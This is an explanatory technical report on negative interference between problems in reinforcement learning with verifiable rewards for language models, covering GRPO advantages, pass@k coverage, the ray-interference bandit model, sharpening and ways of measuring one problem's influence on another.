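# Negative interference between training problems in reinforcement learning of language models

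## How language models are trained on checkable problems, and what interference means

Training a language model on many problems at once can cause negative interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, for every prompt. Researchers have looked for the effect mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. RLVR suits mathematics and programming because a program can check answers in these subjects without human judges. Researchers suspect that getting better at problems a model already solves often can lower its chance of solving harder ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters,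 so it may not apply to other subjects or much larger models.

### From sampled answers to an update

RLVR starts from a base model, which here means the model before this reinforcement learning, whatever earlier training it has had. In each training step, the model gets a batch of problems and writes several complete answers to each, usually 8 or 16. These answers, called rollouts, differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A checker then compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is a program, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In mathematics the checker usually ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

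The procedure next turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the average for its problem, and it sets the sign and size of the update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm, compares each rollout only with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

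Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.47 and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.35. The update pushes strongly toward the correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If seven rollouts are correct, each gets about +0.35 and the single wrong one gets about −2.47. If four are correct, each correct rollout gets about +0.94 and each wrong one gets about −0.94.

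Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on problems where the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Some researchers leave the division out. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) subtracts only the mean, which in the first example gives an advantage of +0.875 for a right answer and −0.125 for a wrong one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time will produce eight failures in about 85% of its groups, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time will do so in more than 99%. (Many recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and that term can still move the parameters when the rewards give no direction.)

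Interference becomes possible at the end of the step, when the procedure adds up the contributions of all the problems in the batch and makes one update to the parameters, which all the problems share. The next step draws new rollouts from the updated model. This is on-policy sampling, in which the model learns only from answers that its current version produces, so a correct answer it has almost stopped writing has almost no chance of being reinforced.

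### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on a single attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the average of pass@k over a set of problems approximates coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within many attempts. Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions, as an invented two-problem example shows.

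| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Pass@1 after training | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Pass@256 before training | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Pass@256 after training | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

Training could barely raise pass@256 on problem A, because a model that succeeds half the time is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Problem B lost most of its contribution to pass@256. But RLVR maximizes the average success rate over the training problems, which is pass@1, and that average rose because the gain of 0.45 on A was much larger than the loss of 0.019 on B.

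A similar pattern in real models prompted the research on interference. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, so base models overtook their trained versions when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. In one training run on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

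Nobody observes p directly, so these figures are estimates. Yue and colleagues draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The result is the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n include a correct one. At the largest k they set n equal to k, so the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0, which makes it noisy for a problem that the model solves once in several hundred tries. At large k, a model may also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, they read the reasoning behind correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for problems where accuracy was above zero but below 5%. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not account for much of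 the coverage, at least on that set.

Researchers still dispute what the fall in coverage means. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that pass@256 has almost no room to rise on most problems that supply a training signal. If one rollout in eight is correct and the true success rate is also 1/8, pass@256 already differs from 1 by about one part in 10^15. They also found that some problems became solvable during training, though a larger number stopped being solvable, and they argue that a falling average does not show that the model gained nothing new. The newly solvable problems are stronger evidence than the point about pass@256, because a single success in eight can also come from a problem whose true success rate is 0.1%, where pass@256 is only 0.23 and has room to rise.

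### Four things that can look alike

The table above doesn't show why problem B got worse. Writers on RLVR have used overlapping terms for several different processes, and a curve of average pass@k doesn't show which of them occurred.

Negative interference, in the strict sense, means that an update made for one problem lowers the probability of correct answers to another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction in parameter space along which its success probability rises fastest. If the inner product of two problems' gradients is negative, a small step that helps one tends to hurt the other. If it is positive, the step tends to help both, which is positive transfer. For example, if a model has just two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for problem A and (−0.5, 1) for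 problem B, the inner product is −0.5, so a small step of size s along A's gradient lowers B's success probability by about 0.5s. The gradients depend on the current parameters, so two problems can interfere at one point in training and help each other at another. The most direct test is to update the model on A alone and compare the log-probability of correct answers to B just before and just after. The change is the influence of A on B.

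Progress on a problem can also stall for lack of signal, which is different from interference. If the model never writes a correct answer to B, then B produces no update of its own and its success rate stays where it was. In that case, the groups for B in the rollout records will contain only failures. A useful control is to train on the hard problems alone, with as many rollouts for each as they had in the mixture. If they still stall, the other problems are not the cause. If they improve alone but stall in the mixture, interference becomes the likelier explanation. Qu and colleagues built their experiments around this comparison. Lack of signal cannot by itself make a success rate fall. In the invented example, it would not explain B's drop from 2% to 0.1%, but it would explain why B then failed to recover, since fewer than one group in a hundred would contain a correct answer. When negative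 interference combines with learning that is slow wherever performance is low, the resulting stall is called ray interference.

Unequal progress does not prove interference either. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that under GRPO, problems learn at different speeds even when they do not affect one another, because the algorithm concentrates on problems with a success rate near one half. By the arithmetic above, the absolute values of the advantages sum to about 7.5 for a problem with four correct rollouts in eight, and to about 5 for a problem with one. In a set of mostly hard problems, the easier ones will therefore improve faster even without interference. Evidence of interference has to show that a problem did worse than it would have without the others.

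Sharpening can happen within a single problem. Suppose a geometry question has two valid solutions, one by algebra that the model writes 30% of the time and one by construction that it writes 10% of the time. The model samples the algebraic solution more often, so training reinforces it more often, and after a while the shares might be 85% and 1%. Chen and colleagues describe this cycle and note that it can continue after the total success rate has stopped rising. A shrinking variety of correct solutions is the sign of this sharpening, and it should appear even in a model trained on that one question. Sharpening toward correct answers cannot lower coverage on the problem where it happens, because pass@k for a single problem depends only on the success rate. In this example the success rate rose from 40% to 86%, so pass@k rose at every k.

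Sharpening toward a wrong answer can make the model worse at a problem. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that when the model's most probable answer is wrong and the correct one is improbable, pushing down wrong rollouts can move probability away from the correct answer and toward the most probable one. Performance on a problem might then decline because of its own updates, without any effect from the rest of the batch, and only training on that problem in isolation would reveal this. Held-out problems never enter training, so they have no updates of their own. A real decline on them must come from updates made for other problems, even if what spread was a sharpened habit such as using one method everywhere.

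Forgetting across training stages differs from interference within a mixture mainly in its timing. The underlying conflict between gradients may be the same, but the earlier problems are no longer in the training data, so they produce no gradients to counteract the decline. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers can identify forgetting by checking whether the decline began when the data changed and whether putting some of the old problems back into the batches prevents it. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time in successive stages and found that relearning one ability could suppress others that the model had consolidated earlier. The term is also used for runs with only one stage. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on hard problems and used "forgetting" to describe its gradual loss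 of accuracy on easier problems, which were never in the training set.

### Easy and hard

In this literature, a problem's difficulty depends on how often the model being trained solves it, not on how hard a human would find it. The cut-offs for easy and hard vary a good deal, and *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to divide computing effort in RLVR, uses two sets of them. The models in the table belong to Qwen, a family of openly available models.

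| Study | Model and test | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 128 answers per problem | none correct | about 30% correct ("easier": about 60%) |
| Cheng and colleagues, main experiments | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 16 answers per problem | 0 to 6.25% correct | 30 to 60% correct |
| Cheng and colleagues, mixed training sets | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 128 answers per problem | none correct | 30 to 60% correct ("very easy": 60 to 90%) |

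An "easy" problem may therefore be one that the model gets wrong seven times in ten. The limit on answer length also affects which problems count as hard. Qu and colleagues let each answer run to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) before judging a problem hard, because a model that is cut off mid-solution fails problems it could have solved.

The two meanings of "hard" only partly overlap. A problem with a success rate of 6.25%, or one correct answer in 16, falls inside the main hard set of Cheng and colleagues. Qu and colleagues would almost certainly exclude it from theirs, because the probability of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts is above 99.9%. A model can also fail all 128 attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If its true success rate is 1%, this happens about 28% of the time.

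These cut-offs affect what an experiment can show. If none of 128 answers is correct, most groups of eight rollouts will give no signal, at least early in training, which is enough to explain a stall without involving other problems. At a success rate of 6.25%, about 40% of groups contain a correct answer, so the model has some chance of learning the problem from that problem's own rollouts. At 30 to 60%, the signal is plentiful, yet Cheng and colleagues found that some problems from that range ended training with success rates close to zero, which they attribute to interference. A lack of signal cannot have started those declines, although it could have made them permanent.

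## Exact results from small models: how learning one problem can set back another

A model with only three adjustable numbers can produce such a decline and is small enough to analyse exactly. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses this model to explain why reinforcement learning systems, such as those that play video games, sometimes stop improving for long stretches and then start again. The paper predates RLVR and involves no language model, but later researchers took the terms "ray interference" and "winner-take-all" from it.

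### Two problems and one shared weight

The model is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. There are two contexts and two actions. The reward is 1 for action 1 in context 1 and for action 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise. Each context represents a mathematics problem, and each action represents a complete answer.

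The learner picks actions at random, with probabilities from a softmax, which turns a score for each action into a probability. With two actions only the difference between the scores matters, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The success probabilities in the two contexts are

J1 = σ(θ1 + θ3)

J2 = σ(θ2 − θ3)

The weight θ1 affects only context 1, and θ2 affects only context 2. The two problems share only the third weight, θ3, which is a bias toward action 1 in both contexts. Raising θ3 therefore helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2.

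Under on-policy sampling, the learner picks the right action in context 1 with probability J1, and only then does it get a reward to learn from. The update in that case follows the gradient of log J1. Multiplying by the probability that it happens gives an expected update of J1 · ∇log J1, which equals ∇J1. Working out the derivatives gives

∇J1 = J1(1 − J1) · (1, 0, 1)

∇J2 = J2(1 − J2) · (0, 1, −1)

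The factor 1 − J1 is the room left for improvement. The factor J1 appears because the learner has to produce a right answer before it can learn from one. Their product is largest at a success rate of one half and shrinks toward zero as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, so a negative cosine means negative interference. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) have an inner product of −1, and each has length √2, so the cosine is −1/2 whatever the success rates are.

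Training on both problems follows the sum of the two gradients. The rate at which J1 changes is the inner product of its own gradient with that sum. If g1 stands for J1(1 − J1) and g2 for J2(1 − J2), then

rate of J1 = 2·g1² − g1·g2

rate of J2 = 2·g2² − g1·g2

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, in the limit of very small steps. The first term in each line is what a problem gains from its own update, and the second is what it loses from the other problem's update. The loss is the same for both problems, so it offsets a larger fraction of the smaller gain.

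### A hard problem next to an easy one

Suppose the learner solves problem 1 in 5% of attempts and problem 2 in half. Then g1 = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and g2 = 0.25. For problem 1, the harder one, the gain is 2 × 0.0475² = 0.0045 and the loss is 0.0475 × 0.25 = 0.0119, so its success rate changes at −0.0074. For problem 2, the gain is 0.125 and the loss is again 0.0119, so its success rate changes at +0.113. The learner gets worse at problem 1 even though that problem is in the training set, yields rewards and contributes to every expected update.

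Schaul and colleagues call such a state winner-take-all, meaning that following the combined gradient improves one problem while all the others stall or get worse. In this bandit, problem 1 gets worse whenever 2·g1 is smaller than g2. With the easy problem at 0.50, that happens when problem 1's success rate is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so a nearly solved problem can get worse too. A drop from 0.95 soon stops because it makes g1 larger, but a drop from 0.05 makes g1 smaller, and the problem then falls further behind.

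When the two equations are integrated numerically from this starting point (a calculation not in the paper), the success rate on the hard problem first falls to about 0.02, by which time the rate on the easy problem has reached about 0.95. The rate on the hard problem then recovers and reaches 0.5 after about 60 units of time. If the hard problem were trained alone from 0.05 with the same weights, it would reach 0.5 in about 12 units.

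Recovery is slow because the learner gets close to a saddle point. The equations have four points where all movement stops. At (0, 0) the learner fails both problems, and any small success moves it away. At (1, 1) it solves both, and nearby paths lead there. The other two, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are saddle points, which paths approach from one direction and leave in another. A winner-take-all phase sends the learner toward one of them. Near (0, 1), the solved problem produces almost no gradient because the learner has nothing left to learn from it, and the unsolved one produces almost none because the learner hardly ever gets it right. With problem 2 fully solved, the success rate on problem 1 would take about 12 units of time to reach 0.5 from 0.05, about 54 from 0.01 and about 500 from 0.001.

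On a graph of total performance, this looks like a plateau. Schaul and colleagues define a plateau as a point where the learning curve stops slowing and starts to speed up, and they measure its flatness by the rate of progress there. At a flatness of about 0.0001, learning took ten times as long as for a learner that improved evenly on both problems. That corresponds to a hard problem with a success rate of about 0.7%.

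How often a learner runs into this depends on where it starts. Schaul and colleagues calculate that if starting points near zero on both problems are spread uniformly by angle around the origin, more than 50% lie in a winner-take-all region; the exact figure is 59%. Near the origin, a point is in such a region if one success rate is less than half the other. Learners that start outside these regions can still hit a plateau. In their simulations, half of the paths that began with J1 + J2 = 0.2 hit one at least as flat as 0.0001, and unequal starts were the most likely to do so.

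### Taking away one ingredient at a time

Ray interference needs both negative interference and learning that slows down where performance is low. In the bandit, each condition can be removed separately to test its effect. Without the shared weight, the two gradients share no component, so the loss terms vanish and the rates become g1² and g2². Supervised learning keeps the shared weight but shows the learner the right action every time, regardless of which action it would have picked. The factor J then drops out of the update, which becomes (1 − J1) · (1, 0, 1) + (1 − J2) · (0, 1, −1). The rates at the same starting point are as follows.

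| Training | Hard problem, at 0.05 | Easy problem, at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, shared weight | −0.0074 | +0.113 |
| On-policy, no shared weight | +0.0023 | +0.0625 |
| Supervised, shared weight | +0.067 | +0.0125 |

Removing the shared weight or switching to supervised learning turns the hard problem's decline into a gain. The gain without the shared weight is small because on-policy learning is still slow at a success rate of 5%. Under supervised learning, the hard problem improves faster than the easy one, but the two still interfere, with a cosine of −1/2 between their gradients. If the easy problem started above 0.525 instead of at 0.50, it would lose ground. That would be less harmful than a decline on the hard problem, because the easy one starts with a much higher success rate. Schaul and colleagues prove that the supervised version has no saddle points or plateaus.

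They get the same result when the learner picks actions uniformly at random during training, because a rare right answer then turns up as often as a common one. They also plot the update when only 10% of the actions are random. At the starting point above, the hard problem would still decline, but at about −0.0033 instead of −0.0074. The later stall would also be shorter, because the learner would still sometimes take the right action, however improbable it had become.

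Supervised learning can also have plateaus. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks (several layers with no non-linear step between them), which learn the patterns in their data one after another, with a plateau before each. Schaul and colleagues were unsure how much that explanation overlaps with their own, since low performance does not slow learning in those networks in the same way.

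### More problems, and weaker interference

For more than two contexts, Schaul and colleagues used simulations. When eight contexts all competed with one another, a typical learner mastered about three of them before its first plateau. It then learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted several times longer than the one before. They suggest two possible explanations. One is that performance on the last contexts falls during every earlier stage, so the learner starts on them with a very low success rate. The other is that each step toward a new context disturbs those already learned and the next steps undo the disturbance, so the learner makes lasting progress only in directions that don't affect the earlier contexts. Making the networks deeper or wider did not change the pattern. Adding actions that were wrong in every context made the task easier, because learning to avoid them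 in one context helped in all the others.

The weaker problem can decline even when the cosine is much closer to zero than −1/2. Schaul and colleagues consider any two problems whose gradients each consist of a direction multiplied by a factor that depends only on the problem's success rate and vanishes as that rate approaches zero. If the cosine is negative, the weaker problem declines when its success rate is below some cut-off, and weaker interference lowers that cut-off. In the bandit, with the easy problem at 50% and gradient directions of equal length, changing the cosine from −0.5 to −0.1 would lower the cut-off from 14.6% to about 2.6%. Many problems that researchers call hard have success rates below even the lower cut-off.

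### How the training method changes which problem loses

The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so when two problems interfere negatively, the weight that the training method gives each one determines which declines. Schaul and colleagues analysed the plain policy gradient, but most RLVR uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues work out how these steps affect the bandit, so the calculation below is new to this report.

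Subtracting the mean changes nothing important. With eight rollouts per problem, it multiplies every expected update by 7/8 and leaves the direction alone. Dividing by the standard deviation does matter. With very many rollouts, the standard deviation of the rewards for problem 1 is √g1, so dividing by it enlarges the problem's update from g1 · (1, 0, 1) to √g1 · (1, 0, 1). The increase is proportionally greatest for problems with success rates near 0 or 1. The rate for the hard problem becomes

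rate of J1 = g1 · (2·√g1 − √g2)

At 0.05 and 0.50 this is 0.0475 × (0.436 − 0.5), or about −0.003. The success rate on the hard problem still falls, but more slowly, and now only if it starts below 0.067.

But real groups are small. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to the update. The last row below shows the GRPO update averaged over all possible groups of eight.

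| Update rule | Hard problem, at 0.05 | Easy problem, at 0.50 | Hard problem declines if it starts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | −0.0074 | +0.113 | 0.146 |
| GRPO, unlimited rollouts | −0.0030 | +0.196 | 0.067 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | −0.0102 | +0.190 | 0.114 |

The rules take steps of different sizes, so the rates are best compared within a row. Under the plain policy gradient, the hard problem loses about 6.5% as much as the easy one gains. Under GRPO, it loses 1.6% as much with unlimited rollouts and 5.4% as much with eight. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore protects a hard problem much less in practice than the idealised formula suggests. With unlimited rollouts, it also reduces the share of low starts in a winner-take-all region from 59% to 31%, but with eight the share returns to 59% for starts close enough to zero, where almost every useful group contains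 exactly one correct answer.

Training for a different objective can reverse this outcome. Some researchers train directly for pass@k, which multiplies each problem's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the problem's success rate. For k = 10, the weight is about 6.3 at a success rate of 0.05 and about 0.02 at 0.50. Under this objective, the bandit's success rate would rise on the hard problem and fall on the easy one.

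Barakat and colleagues show this reversal in their own bandit problem. Its two prompts look almost identical to the learner but have opposite correct answers, so their gradients have a cosine of −0.98. The learner starts with success rates of about 0.86 on one prompt and 0.10 on the other. One step of training for pass@10 raises the average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers the average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. Barakat and colleagues also prove that if no pair of prompts interferes negatively, improving pass@k by a small step cannot lower pass@1, however unequal the weights are.

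### Competing answers to a single problem

Each problem in the bandit has one right answer, but a mathematics problem usually has many correct derivations and many wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues analyse how these derivations compete for probability within one softmax. On-policy training weights the expected update for each answer by that answer's probability. A correct answer that the model rarely writes is therefore rarely reinforced and has a small expected update, and one with zero probability gets no update.

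This also means that a correct answer can lose probability when another correct answer is already more likely. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 70% of the time, another 10% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. A policy-gradient step of size 1 on the scores changes these shares to about 74.7%, 9.5% and 15.8%. The second answer loses probability even though it earns a reward whenever it appears, because the first answer's score rises much more. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendency in a simulated softmax with 50 possible answers. Supervised training on both correct answers brought them to equal probabilities within ten steps, while the policy gradient favoured the one that was already more likely.

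Their third point is the effect of penalties mentioned earlier. Because of the softmax, penalising one wrong answer gives the largest boost to whichever other answer is already the most probable. For example, a model might give its most common wrong answer 70% of the time, a second wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct answer 10% of the time. Penalising a single sample of the second wrong answer, with a step of 0.5, changes these shares to about 80.6%, 10.9% and 8.5%. The correct answer becomes less likely even though the penalty was for a wrong one. Ren and Sutherland described this in 2025 as the "squeezing effect", mainly in methods that learn from answers collected in advance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates their analysis and notes that GRPO also produces negative gradients.

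This third effect may not carry over to GRPO as fully as the example suggests. The advantages within a GRPO group sum to zero, so in a one-step softmax the boosts to unsampled answers cancel, and with rewards of 0 and 1 a group that contains a correct answer raises that answer's score and lowers the scores of the sampled wrong ones. But a language model writes an answer token by token. If several rollouts begin the same way and all turn out wrong, every advantage after that shared beginning is negative, and the squeezing effect can operate there. Nguyen and colleagues' runs also used three reward levels, with −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for other failures. A group of wrong answers could therefore still produce an update that favours those in the required format.

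These three results each concern a single problem. They explain sharpening, in which probability concentrates on answers the model already favours. Interference between problems also requires shared parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues support that part of their argument with measurements on language models.

### Many problems and no answer key

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) extends the analysis from a pair of problems to hundreds, for a different kind of training called label-free RLVR. Nobody supplies the correct answers in this training, so the language model writes several answers to each problem, and those that agree with the majority earn the reward. Accuracy tends to rise at first and then collapse, sometimes until the language model gives the same answer to every problem. He et al. had found this training stable with up to 128 problems and unreliable with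 512 or more. In Ding's model, the difference comes from parameters that the problems share.

Each of N problems in the model has two possible answers, plus and minus. The score for plus on problem i is u_i + λv, where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets the strength of the coupling. If p is the probability of plus and the learner samples three answers, the majority vote pushes the score by

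F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

on average, which is always toward the answer that is already ahead. Random batches give each u_i only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from every problem. If half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, their pushes on v cancel. A small chance imbalance will grow, however, as long as the problems are undecided, which in the simplest case means that p lies between 0.21 and 0.79. Once the problems have made up their minds, in the sense that p has moved outside that range, the imbalance dies away.

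The outcome is therefore a race between individual problems becoming confident and the shared imbalance growing. More problems slow the first process and leave the second unchanged. The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is a number that is larger for less confident models.

Ding derived four predictions and confirmed them in simulations of this model:

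- Collapse sets in sharply as the number of problems grows. With λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of about 62% for each problem's preferred answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. In runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.
- The threshold varies roughly as 1/λ². The fitted exponent was −2.22, and Ding attributes the excess to the dependence of δ on λ.
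- Batch size matters little. A sixteenfold increase only raised the threshold from 355 problems to 765.
- Models that start out confident enough do not collapse. Not one problem changed its answer in 18 such configurations, even in much longer training.

The theory also allows for a protective coupling, in which becoming more confident on one problem makes the learner more confident in its existing answers to others. When this coupling was strong enough, no simulated run collapsed at any number of problems tested.

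The best evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse comes from Ding, who trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare two sums of three digits. A version built so that no parameter could push all its answers the same way collapsed in none of 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared bias to that version, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs.

Predicting whether a particular network would collapse went less well, as Ding acknowledges. Forecasts based on the coupling measured before any reinforcement learning fell on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, while always forecasting collapse would have scored 73%. However, the forecasts ranked the runs well by risk. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though its initial G was zero to three decimal places, which should have made it safe. The couplings also changed during training, which the theory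 does not allow for. A bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different arbitrary rule. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

Ordinary RLVR, where a checker rewards only correct answers, should not produce this kind of collapse, although the two settings have a similar early instability. In the bandit of Schaul and colleagues, the gap between the two problems' scores changes at a rate of 3(g1 − g2). While both success rates are below one half, the leading problem has the larger g, so its lead grows. Once both are above one half, the lead shrinks. With true rewards, the only stable outcome is solving both problems, so a setback is in principle temporary, although a real training run may stop long before the recovery. With majority voting,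 giving every problem the same answer is also stable, because all the samples agree and the reward is at its maximum.

### Where the negative sign comes from

These models show the effects of negative interference, but they cannot show whether two given mathematics problems interfere. Schaul and colleagues built in the conflict by making the right action in each context the wrong one in the other. If action 1 were right in both contexts, learning in either would push the shared weight in the same direction, and the cosine would be +1/2. At success rates of 0.05 and 0.50, the hard problem's success rate would then rise at 0.016, more than three times as fast as it would alone. Schaul and colleagues also note that learning one component can help another, and that some complex multi-task systems show no visible plateaus.

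In language models, it seems that learning one problem can either help or hinder learning another. When Qu and colleagues paired a hard problem with an easy one, they found that an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem slightly sped it up.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports little conflict between the gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts, and *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) found that gradients from different subjects can be almost perpendicular even when training on one substantially damages another. The bandit suggests one way small cosines could still matter. Inner products add up over a batch, so a hundred easy problems, each with a cosine of −0.01 to the same hard problem, would together oppose it as strongly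 as one easy problem with a cosine of −1. If the signs were mixed, most of that effect would cancel.

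## Measuring the influence of one problem on another

Researchers have to estimate the sign of an interaction in a language model because they can't determine it from the model's design, the way they can with the bandit's shared weight. They either compare gradients or check how an update changed the probability of an answer. Both approaches start from the same first-order formula.

### The influence formula

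Suppose the model writes answer y to problem x, and the answer gets advantage A. Let g(x, y) stand for the gradient of log π(y|x), the log-probability that the model gives to that answer. A policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes the parameters by η · A · g(x, y). If the step is small, the log-probability of an answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by the inner product of that parameter change with the second answer's own gradient:

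change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · ⟨g(x, y), g(x′, y′)⟩

Nguyen and colleagues define influence in RLVR as this expression, which has an error on the order of η². Its sign depends on both the advantage and the inner product. In a model with two parameters, where the correct answer to problem B has the gradient (1, 1) and η is 0.01, four possible rollouts for problem A would affect that answer as follows.

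| Rollout for A | Advantage | Gradient | Inner product | Change in log-probability of B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | (2, 0) | +2 | +0.02 |
| Correct | +1 | (1, −3) | −2 | −0.02 |
| Wrong | −1 | (0, 2) | +2 | −0.02 |
| Wrong | −1 | (−3, 1) | −2 | +0.02 |

A change of −0.02 makes the answer about 2% less likely in relative terms. In the third row, the harm comes from penalizing a wrong answer to A. That answer might use a method that B needs, so making it less likely also makes the right answer to B less likely.

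GRPO adds up these contributions over a whole group, and the sum can have a different sign from the inner products. Suppose four of eight rollouts for A are correct, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.94 and each wrong one about −0.94. If each correct rollout has an inner product of 4 with B's answer and each wrong one has an inner product of 5, the sum is about −3.75, so B's answer becomes less likely even though every inner product is positive. If all eight inner products were 5, the sum would be zero.

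A problem usually has many correct answers, and the formula follows only one of them. The success-rate gradients that Barakat and colleagues compare cover them all. In the same notation, with p for the success rate,

change in p(x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x′)⟩

∇p(x) is the average of reward times g(x, y) over the model's own answers, so wrong answers contribute zero. The inner product of this gradient for two problems is the sum of the inner products of g for every pair of correct answers, one from each problem, weighted by how often the model writes them. It is better for deciding whether problem B got worse, but it is hard to estimate when correct answers to B are rare.

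Both formulas assume plain gradient steps. Most training runs use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps, so the formulas only approximate the effect of a real update.

### Why nobody computes the full table

Measuring the influence of every problem on every other would require a gradient for each answer and an inner product for each pair of answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained on about 40,000 problems. With four answers per problem and a model of 1.5 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the gradients would fill about 480 terabytes and form nearly 13 billion pairs, and the measurements would be out of date after one update to the model.

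Generating the answers takes even more time than computing the gradients. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, timed one training step of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 128 and answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Generating the answers took about 320 seconds, and computing the gradients took about 36.

Most researchers therefore compute gradients for a small part of the model or compress them. Nguyen and colleagues avoid gradients altogether.

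### A probe set in place of gradients

Before training, Nguyen and colleagues have the base model write four answers to each training prompt and keep these answers as a fixed probe set. During training, they measure how much an update changes the log-probability of each answer. The average change for correct answers gives the direction of the influence, and the mean squared change for all answers gives its strength.

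During training, the squared change grew and the average change for correct answers drifted downward. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that learning some problems increasingly hurts performance on others, and they take the growing squared change as a sign that the model distinguishes poorly between problems. They also found that a similar measure on held-out problems tracks the loss of coverage.

The before-and-after idea is older than RLVR. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied it to value-based methods, in which a learner predicts the future reward of each action. They measured how much an update raised the squared prediction error on a sample of stored experience, counting an average improvement as zero. To summarise a whole run, they averaged only the worst tenth of its training phases, because a few damaging phases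 can destabilise learning and a plain average, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' probe, might hide them.

A more serious difficulty is that the base model's correct answers can become less likely on average while the model gets better at the problem. Suppose the base model has 20 correct solutions, each with a probability of 2%, so it succeeds 40% of the time. After training, it writes one of them 80% of the time and each of the others 0.25% of the time. Its success rate has risen to about 85%, but the average log-probability of the 20 solutions has fallen by 1.79, a sixfold drop in their geometric mean probability.

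This follows from an identity that Nguyen and colleagues do not give. For a single problem, added up over all updates since the base model,

average change for correct base answers = ln(p now / p at the start) − D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new mixes of correct answers. D is never negative, and it is zero only if the correct answers keep their relative shares. In the example, the success rate contributes +0.75 and the divergence takes away 2.54. A rise in the probe measure on a problem therefore guarantees that the success rate rose. A fall may mean that the model got worse, or only that it now favours a few of its old solutions, which is sharpening.

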